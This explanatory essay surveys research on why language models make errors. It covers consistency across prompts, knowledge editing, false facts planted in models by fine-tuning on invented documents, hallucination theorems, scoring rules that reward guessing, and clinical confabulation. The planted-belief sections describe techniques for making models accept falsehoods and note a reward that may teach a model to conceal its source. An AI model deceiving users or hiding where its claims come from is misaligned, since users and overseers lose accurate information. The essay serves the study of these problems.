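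Others doubt that an internal state would be enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world, but that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, for which the evidence is inconclusive. A more sweeping objection is that a system built only to predict the next word can't believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some areas. There is a separate dispute about whether a model that tracked the truth could still be indifferent to it.

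Classifying errors doesn't require deciding whether "belief" is the right word for them. The tests of integration concern a model's behavior, and an error that passes them will turn up in other answers either way.

### Consistent across wordings, less so across tasks

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, examined whether errors that no one had planted in a model fit with its other answers. They compared GPT-4o's mistakes across prompts. The mistakes stayed the same when the wording or even the language changed, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein conclude that the model's answers may not reflect a single picture of the world.

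This resembles Model B more than Model C. Errors that persist from one language to another are not noise, and they can't depend on a particular string of words. But if GPT-4o had simply held a false version of the facts, its mistakes should have carried over to other tasks more often. However, a different task may also be harder. A model could use the same false fact in both tasks but make a mistake in a later reasoning step, which would make its two answers disagree.

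There is some evidence that larger models are more consistent. MASK, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, first has to establish what a model believes, and it includes checks that those stated beliefs are consistent. Larger models pass more of these checks. But they also know more, and correct answers tend to agree with one another because they all agree with the facts, so this result doesn't show that larger models' errors fit better with the rest of what they accept. To learn about errors, a tester would have to measure consistency among the false answers alone.

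Correct answers can also be isolated from the rest of what a model accepts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when the other speakers favoured Jacob Palis.

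Xu and colleagues wanted to know which correct answers would hold. For each fact they collected about eight related questions, on matters such as prerequisites and implications, and combined the results into one score:

S = p* · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)^(1/m)

p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the same figure for the m related questions. A model that always answers the main question correctly but answers each related question correctly only half the time scores 0.5. The researchers ranked the perfectly stable answers by this score and compared the top 35 percent with the bottom 35 percent. With one piece of interference from another speaker, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the top group and 28.8 points in the bottom group. Three other models showed a similar gap.

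Fit with related answers therefore predicts resistance to challenge to some extent, at least for correct answers. The score can't be used on errors as it stands, because it counts how many neighbouring answers are right, not how many agree with the main one. It may partly measure how well a model knows a subject. The fall to 33.8 percent is still a useful warning for anyone testing errors, because it shows that being dropped under pressure doesn't distinguish a false answer from many true ones.

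### Directions without a map

It is hard to measure whether a false answer about the world fits with the rest of what a model accepts, because people can disagree about what follows from what. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, chose a case where fit has an exact meaning. They trained networks similar to GPT-2 only on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, covering 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic conditions, and a third from random walks.

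Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has a map, so Vafa and colleagues needed a test that covers more than the next move. They illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 in which play continues until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

Their main test uses a simple property of maps. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, exactly the same continuations are possible from there. Let L(s) be the continuations that a network allows after a route s, counting a turn as allowed if its probability is above 0.01. Whenever s₁ and s₂ end in the same place with the same destination, a network with an accurate map should give

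L(s₁) = L(s₂)

The "compression" score is in effect the share of such pairs for which the test finds no continuation that the network allows after only one of the two routes. For two different positions, a "distinction" score measures how many of the continuations that should separate them the network gets right. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones chosen at random.

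| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and one of the two trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time. But those two networks usually treated a single place as if it were different places, and replacing one turn in ten made most of their routes fail.

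Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's directions implied. They kept the real intersections and added false streets only when they couldn't explain a route without them. For the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled northwest that ran east and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

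The control helps test whether the errors are random. If the network had a correct map and made occasional mistakes in reading it, its errors should have looked like the control's, and they didn't. They also didn't add up to a different but possible Manhattan, at least not one with the intersections in their real places. The errors had some structure, but they didn't fit a consistent alternative map. How much this matters in practice depends on the task, since the network that produced this impossible map handled detours well.

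These small networks were trained only on directions, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best score among the eight models was 0.53. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may well do better.

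### What an edit should change

When an error arises naturally, the tester doesn't know what the model was trained on, or whether its other answers would have been the same without the error. Planting a false fact avoids this problem, because the tester can compare the model before and after.

Anyone running the experiment must decide which other answers should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of editing a model's answer for the US president from Biden to Trump. The first lady should then change, but the capital, currency, language and continent should not. The edit is too isolated if the first lady stays the same, and it has done damage if the currency changes.

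Answers can change together without any logical connection. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the facts a model represents after an edit as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

where F is what it represented before, ΔF is the intended change and R(ΔF) is everything else that changed, known as ripple effects. Some of these concern the same person or thing, as when editing someone's birthplace alters other details about them. Others affect facts that have no obvious link to the edit but overlap with it inside the network. An error that spreads in this second way reaches many answers without fitting any of them, so a count of changed answers can't measure integration. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) adds that editing studies usually check a list of related facts drawn up in advance, which leaves unexpected damage elsewhere undetected.

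### Planted facts that take root

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough version of this experiment in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a new league, while others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights associated with it, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true.

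Their tests check much the same things as the four tests of integration. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, and told the edited model that its training had included something false and to answer from first principles.

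The three methods produced different kinds of error. A model given the false fact in its prompt used it in code and estimates but often abandoned it under pressure. Altering the weights often taught the model one aspect of the fact and little else. Training on documents usually produced errors that did well on all the tests, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model can therefore pass one test and fail another. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing it.

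Slocum and colleagues planted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, then had it think for longer before answering and told it to look for contradictions. Its acceptance of the false facts barely changed. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. A user who asks a model to check its work may therefore get a longer defence of the same error.

Variety in the training documents made an error spread. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions about consequences and on other tasks. If natural errors work the same way, a superstition that appears in stories, jokes and advice columns should be better integrated than a wrong date that a hundred websites copied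 from one, even if models repeat both equally often. The experiment doesn't test this guess, because real training text also contains contradictory accounts.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models with ordinary truth probes, which classed most of the facts planted through invented documents as true and the original facts as false. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to separate planted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible, including all those about events after the model's original training text ended. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this problem of mistaking a property that coincides with truth for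 truth itself.

### One model for many false facts

Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would treat any fact placed in a special part of its prompt as part of its existing knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, then tested it on facts that weren't in the training documents.

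The belief rate counts a reply only if it relies on the fact without attributing it to the prompt, which is a sensible way to separate accepting a fact from going along with it. The original model often went along with a false fact but nearly always attributed it to the prompt, so its belief rate on simple questions was only 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. In one example, the model's reply also included invented supporting detail and described the true account as out of date, so an integrated error can lead to further errors that reinforce it.

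The model stuck to the new facts less reliably when a user objected. Sutradhar and Roger had the user ask whether the model was sure, and then say that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The model abandoned the facts more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, and this raised the belief rate on several tests. A high score on a measure of belief is weaker evidence once developers have trained on that measure, and the researchers warn that the reward may simply have taught the model not to mention the source.

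Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented river. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference. This complicates the results for planted facts in general. If such training makes a model more likely to accept made-up things of all kinds, its acceptance of the planted fact's consequences may have less to do with that fact. Sutradhar and Roger also found evidence against this explanation. When they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered in the models' internal activity, models trained on one false fact still registered other false facts as false.

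Planted facts show that a model can hold an error that is integrated with the rest of what it accepts, but not how common such errors are among those models make by themselves. A planted falsehood is supported by tens of thousands of documents written for that purpose, whereas most natural errors come from scattered and conflicting text. Wolfram and Schein's results suggest that natural errors are often less well integrated.

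### Agreement with the conversation so far

A false claim can also fit with what the model has just written but conflict with what it would say in a new conversation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models tended to answer first and justify afterwards. For example, if a model starts by saying that a prime number is not prime, it then has to justify that answer with factors, and any factors it gives will be wrong.

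The researchers then asked the models about the false claims separately. ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. These figures would mean less if the models also rejected true claims at a high rate. Taken at face value, they show that the models produced most of the false justifications to match an earlier answer and didn't accept them outside that conversation, so most were not integrated errors.

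Snowballing can make an error look better supported than it is. The explanation agrees with the answer and later remarks agree with the explanation, so a reader who sees only one conversation finds a consistent position. Snowballing may also partly explain why Chakrabarti found that later fabrications in a run varied less than the first, since the text already written leaves fewer ways to continue.

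When a user challenges an answer, the objection becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can also influence the next reply. The model might keep its answer because of stored knowledge or because of its earlier replies, and it might change its answer because of doubt or a tendency to agree with whoever spoke last. Asking the same question in a new conversation, with the objection but without the model's first answer, would help to separate these explanations.

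### Restating data the model has reason to disbelieve

Sometimes the conversation and the model's stored knowledge conflict from the start. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak history, culture and places into sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names or dates swapped for other real ones, and some contained invented names. If stored knowledge interferes with restating the input, the models should have made more mistakes with the false lists.

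On a scale from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list, the swapped versions scored only 0.049 points lower than the true ones. At least some of the uncertainty comes from the models that graded the sentences. With another grader, which agreed less well with human judgments, the gap was 0.177. Even the better grader scored true sentences higher than people did, by more than 0.049 points. An instruction to treat the lists as authoritative made almost no difference.

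The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models often failed to recognize false lists. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify the lists as true, swapped or invented, the best model was right 54 percent of the time and the small ones did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. A model that has learned nothing about a date has no basis for rejecting a false one. When the researchers grouped the lists by how each model had classified them, only the small models were clearly less faithful to the lists they had classified as false, and those models could barely tell true lists from false ones.

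When asked to restate a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet. Both replies were faithfulness errors because they departed from the list, but both agreed with the facts. If the model had written 2013 as instructed, the sentence would have been false, but it wouldn't have been evidence that the model accepted that date. To test whether it did, someone would have to ask about the battle in a new conversation, without the list.

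## Guessing: errors on facts the model could not have learned

A stranger's birthday implies little that can be tested, and a model whose training text never gave the date can't have learned a false one from that text. If the model names a date anyway, it is natural to call its answer a guess. Some theorists argue that models trained to predict text are bound to make such errors, and that the usual way of grading models then causes many of them to persist.

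### Why a good predictor makes things up

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from rules a model can learn from other examples. An arbitrary fact doesn't follow from anything else in the training text. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

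They then make conditions as favourable as possible. The training text contains no errors, the world never changes, and each document states at most one arbitrary fact. A pretrained model should still write falsehoods, for these reasons:

1. The training text leaves facts out. If someone collected more text from the same source, some of the facts in it would be new. Statisticians call the share of new ones the missing mass.
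2. The training text provides an estimate of that share, known as the Good–Turing estimate. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of statements. If many facts have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet.
3. A calibrated model has to leave room for new facts. Calibration here means that statements the model writes with a given probability are, on average, equally frequent in real text. A model that only repeated statements from its training text would give new facts a probability of zero, which is too low.
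4. The model can't tell which new statements are true. Plausible falsehoods far outnumber unseen facts, so nearly all the probability it reserves for new statements goes to falsehoods.

If n is the number of training documents, then with at least 99 percent probability

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once)/n − miscalibration − 300 · (facts)/(possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The bound is the same for any network design but varies with the kind of fact. A model could therefore have a high minimum error rate on what people ate for lunch and a low one on capital cities.

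### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The share seen once is 200/1,000, or 20 percent, so about one in five further statements from the same source would give a new person's birthday. A calibrated model writes about new people equally often. It has no basis for choosing the date, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365, and its overall error rate is

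0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.1995

The 20 percent is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements concern 100 people with eight mentions each, the text covers 300 people and two thirds of them appear only once, but the rate is still 20 percent. The errors are about birthdays the text left out, so a model that memorised the dates of all 200 people who appear once would have the same error rate. Those 200 dates only help to estimate how many birthdays are missing.

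The numbers are too small for the theorem to guarantee anything. With n at 1,000, the last term is 0.22, which alone cancels the 20 percent. A million statements would reduce it to 0.007, but the third term would still be too large. Each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right one, so that term is 300/364, or 0.82. A later version of the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which also allows for prompts and for "I don't know", replaces the third term with 2/364, or about 0.005, but its sampling term is larger and takes about 100 million statements to fall to 0.015.

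### Writing compared with checking

The later version follows from a more general result, in which Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with checking one. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the checker. If there are |E| possible falsehoods, a statement counts as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. Then

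error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in checking) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration: it compares how often the model's own output falls above the threshold with how often real text does.

In the birthday example, 20 percent of the true statements concern people who do not appear in the model's training data. The model gives each possible birthday for these people such a low probability that the true statements fall below the threshold, and the checker wrongly rejects them. Because true statements make up half the test, the error rate in checking is 10 percent. Doubling this gives an error rate of 20 percent in writing.

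This approach also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, because a checker can fail for other reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3 used the wrong method on a question that anyone can work out, so its answer was not a guess about an unlearnable fact.

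### How well the theory holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They trained these models on lists of film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate could be half the share without violating the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the share, and miscalibration rose too.

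The theorem also allows a less calibrated model to hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-small, this cut hallucination by about 40 percent, probably because the model concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well. Its accuracy stayed about the same but would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10 percent. The experiments are better evidence that rare facts and errors are linked than of how strong the link is.

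The theorem's assumptions are a more serious limitation. The bound requires that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Without the second assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training text, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound eventually becomes vacuous. Real facts are also often partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model may learn their habits and hallucinate less.

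Post-training can also reduce calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore explains why a base model makes things up, but not why a chatbot still does after post-training.

### Arbitrary facts and orderly guesses

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary, whereas Farquhar and colleagues call an answer arbitrary when it changes with the random seed. Kalai's birthday is an example of both, since nobody can work out the date and the model gave three different ones. But a model can still give the same answer every time when asked about an arbitrary fact.

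A model that has no information about a particular person may still have plenty about people in general. Birthdays are spread fairly evenly through the year, so sensible guesses about them will scatter. Some first names are more common than others, so a model asked to name an obscure English farmer of 1850 would do well to guess "John" every time, and a tester who repeated the question would see the same error each time. Model A's dates for village libraries come from the same kind of general knowledge, which narrows the answer to a decade.

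A guess can also combine general knowledge with some knowledge of the person. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from the same university in 2001. GPT-4o's answer is too close to have been drawn at random, with equal probability, from all dissertations.

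The spread of a model's answers reflects the range of likely answers as well as how little the model has learned about the case. If errors are guesses, they should follow how often each answer occurs in the group the missing fact belongs to, which would make them patterned whether or not they are stable.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training can reduce guessing, but the results vary widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5 nano made up an answer for 0.5 percent of the names, and Llama 3.2 3B did so for 92 percent.

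Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that deducts L = t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

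| Threshold t | Penalty L | 80% sure | 30% sure | A stranger's birthday (1 in 365) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −1.80 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −6.00 | −8.97 |

Guessing the birthday improves a model's expected score only when wrong answers carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in each question so that models can adjust to it. They also want the penalty added to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little if developers still chose models by their accuracy on other tests.

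### What models do when they are told the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative average scores, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

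The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. Under a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. These results support the argument that ordinary grading discourages developers from adopting such remedies. Like semantic entropy, this remedy can catch only errors that vary between answers.

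*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering despite warnings about penalties, and their average scores became negative as the penalties grew. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. This shows that rewriting a test's instructions won't be enough. It doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because developers hadn't built these models to do well under such rules.

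Training with the penalties is the obvious next step, but it has proved awkward. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method that stated the target in the prompt failed to teach a model to behave differently at different targets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets around this by having the model state a confidence p with each answer and averaging the reward over all thresholds. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

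v − (p − v)²

A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer with 10 percent confidence scores −0.01. The user can choose a confidence threshold afterwards and ignore any answer below it.

### "Shameless guesses"

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the word "hallucination" makes ordinary guessing look like madness. At school, he filled in "C" on multiple-choice questions when he didn't know the answer. In principle, a student could also guess in an essay and write that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910, since a tiny chance of a mark is better than none. Students seldom do this because they would be embarrassed, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model. Alexander is therefore more interested in why models sometimes don't hallucinate, which he attributes to companies training much of the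 guessing out of them.

The comparison makes the errors easier to understand, but it describes pretraining less accurately than it describes exams. In pretraining, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and any probability it gives to wrong ones increases its loss. Alexander's statement that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones overlooks this penalty. A definite answer appears only when a program picks one token from those probabilities. A network could spread its probability almost evenly across the possible dates of a stranger's birthday and still produce "3 July" with no sign of doubt.

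Alexander goes further and says that the model knows what it is doing. As evidence, he says that researchers who observe a model during a hallucination see features related to deception, so it fails a kind of lie-detector test. The essay cites no study for this, but the source may be work by Hendrycks and colleagues that he described in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*. They found a pattern in a network's activity that seemed to represent truth, and they used its strength as a makeshift lie detector. The detector gave a slight signal of dishonesty even during a mostly honest answer.

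A result of this kind wouldn't establish deception, because researchers use "lie" in different ways. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses the word for any falsehood and explicitly attributes no intention to the model, which didn't produce the replies in that study because they were written in advance. Anthropic defines a lie more strictly, as a statement the model believes is false.

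A long-shot guess could fail even the stricter test. If a model gives 3 July one chance in 365, it could well represent "Kalai was born on 3 July" as false, even though it has no better date. Alexander planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" but dropped the title for much the same reason, that the model is giving its best guess. Even if the claim about deception features is correct, it may show only that the network represents the answer as improbable.

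### Whether a guesser has to know it is guessing

"Guess" can mean an answer with little evidence behind it, or an answer from someone who knows they have little evidence. Alexander's student guesses in the second sense, but the statistical argument requires only the first. Kalai and Vempala's model writes falsehoods because it can't distinguish them from unseen facts, and their proof doesn't require the model to represent its own ignorance.

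Some evidence supports the second meaning in models. The four models that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested abstained more when the threshold was higher, so they must have had some information about which answers were doubtful. But a test-taker who knew which answers were unlikely to be right, and could act on that knowledge, wouldn't end up with a negative score. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found wrong answers at many levels of confidence, including many above 0.8. If those figures reflect how the model represents its own answers, it did not represent its most confident errors as guesses.

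A model may also represent its uncertainty correctly but fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* favours this explanation, describing a disconnect between confidence and action. The remedy would then be to train the model to act on the confidence estimates it already has, whereas a model with poor estimates needs better ones.

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be guessing, just as a student who always fills in "C" is guessing and knows it. Sampling the model at temperature 1 and comparing its answers with the frequencies in the relevant group would be more informative than checking whether its answer is stable. Ten different birthdays suggest ignorance, but Model B's ten identical answers of 1921 do not, unless most English villages opened their libraries that year.

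### Errors on well-documented facts

The statistical argument doesn't cover facts that appear many times in the training text. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for these errors, because authors publicise their work and most real references should therefore appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem doesn't cover popular misconceptions either, because it assumes error-free training text. Calling all these errors guesses would hide that the model had the information it needed about the references and had misleading information about the misconceptions.

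*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) instead separates false memorisation, which is an error about something in the training data, from false generalisation, which is an error about a new case. Further training can in principle correct false memorisation, but Xu considers false generalisation unavoidable because past experience never guarantees what comes next. For example, a turkey that is fed at the same time every day has excellent evidence that the feeding will continue, but that prediction is wrong on the day the farmer kills it.

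Xu also argues that answering "I don't know" does not fully solve the problem. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the question. This argument does not apply to a stranger's birthday, which cannot be derived from a rule. But a model has to determine whether it can work out the answer to a new question, and it can get that wrong too.

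## Confabulation: from memory disorders to language models

Some patients with memory disorders describe events that never happened to them, or that happened decades ago, as recent memories. They don't realize they are guessing, and they don't intend to deceive anyone. Psychiatrists call this confabulation, and some writers prefer the word to "hallucination" for the false output of language models. What these patients say is far from random, so if the comparison holds, models' errors should be fairly systematic too.

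### False memories

Doctors first described confabulation in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss that mostly affects heavy drinkers. Confabulation also occurs after head injuries and burst blood vessels in the brain, and in some dementias. The philosopher William Hirstein, in *Introduction*, gives the example of a former office worker who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory, although he retired 20 years ago.

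Such patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Some also act on what they say. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, describe a patient who tried to leave his hospital room to go shopping because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs.

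Clinicians call a confabulation provoked if it answers a direct question and spontaneous if nothing prompts it, as *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains. By that standard, nearly everything a chatbot makes up is provoked, though a request for a biography can produce invented details that nobody asked about.

Most confabulations are plausible. In studies by Dalla Barba, La Corte and others, less than 5 percent were bizarre or fantastic. Much more often, patients reported something they had done many times as a single event. For example, a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome how her illness began. Her answer, implausible only because of her age, was that she had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor.

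An experiment from the same research group suggests a reason. Patients studied a series of items, some shown once and others four times. Unlike amnesic patients who didn't confabulate, those who did tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once.

Model A's errors about Harrow Fen are similar, since it gives a date typical of English villages as a fact about this one. If confabulation is the right comparison, a model's false answers should be typical of similar cases and therefore patterned.

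The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this idea to Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901 and adds that patients fill the gaps with real memories that they place at the wrong time. A model that names a former president as the current one makes a comparable mistake.

Dalla Barba and La Corte reject the gap-filling explanation because patients don't fill every gap. When asked what they did on 13 March 1985, patients tend to say "I don't know", as healthy people do. But *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient who, like an earlier patient, confabulated unusually often on such questions. Patients therefore seem to differ in when they abstain, as language models do.

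### False explanations

Many researchers also use "confabulation" for sincere but false explanations of one's own behavior. In the classic case, from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere only and a snow scene to his right hemisphere only. He then pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, and he explained that he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

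People without brain damage do something similar. In an experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps. Many then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

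In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) discusses an older study by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the stockings' softness or colour and never mentioned position.

Not every false answer of this kind is a confabulation. Someone might have seen the right-hand pair as brighter and chosen it for that reason. Their explanation is then accurate, and only their belief about brightness is false. Someone else might take "Why did you choose that pair?" as a request for good reasons, not causes. Bortolotti reserves the word "confabulation" for people who offer a cause without knowing the actual one. *Confabulation and conversation* also argues for a concept broad enough to include healthy people, while others keep the original concept, which covers only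 false memories.

### Hirstein's definition

Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* (2005) offers a definition that covers both false memories and false explanations. A person confabulates if all of the following are true:

1. **The person makes a claim.** The retired office worker says that he was at the office yesterday.
2. **The person believes it.** This rules out lies.
3. **The claim is ill-grounded.** The man has no memory of yesterday that could support it.
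4. **The person doesn't know that it is ill-grounded.** This rules out deliberate guesses.
5. **The person should know that it is ill-grounded.** Someone with a healthy brain would notice the problem.
6. **The person is confident.** This rules out hesitant suggestions.

In *Confabulation and delusion*, Langdon explains Hirstein's view that confabulation requires both a fault in the person's knowledge and a fault in the process that should stop ungrounded claims. This describes some model errors well. A model whose training data didn't include Kalai's birthday lacks the knowledge, and if it gives a date anyway, nothing has stopped the ungrounded claim.

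A claim can meet the definition even if it is true. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the definition should leave out falsity because the same process can produce a true or a false account. If a model had happened to give Kalai's correct birthday, the answer would have been just as ill-grounded, but a test that counts only wrong answers would have missed it.

The belief requirement is harder to apply. Model C is the best candidate for a false belief, but if it learned the 1921 date from a mistaken website, its claim has some grounds. Model A has no grounds for any particular year, but a model that gives ten different years hardly seems to believe any of them. Under a strict reading, only an integrated error without a source would qualify as confabulation, and it is unclear how many model errors do.

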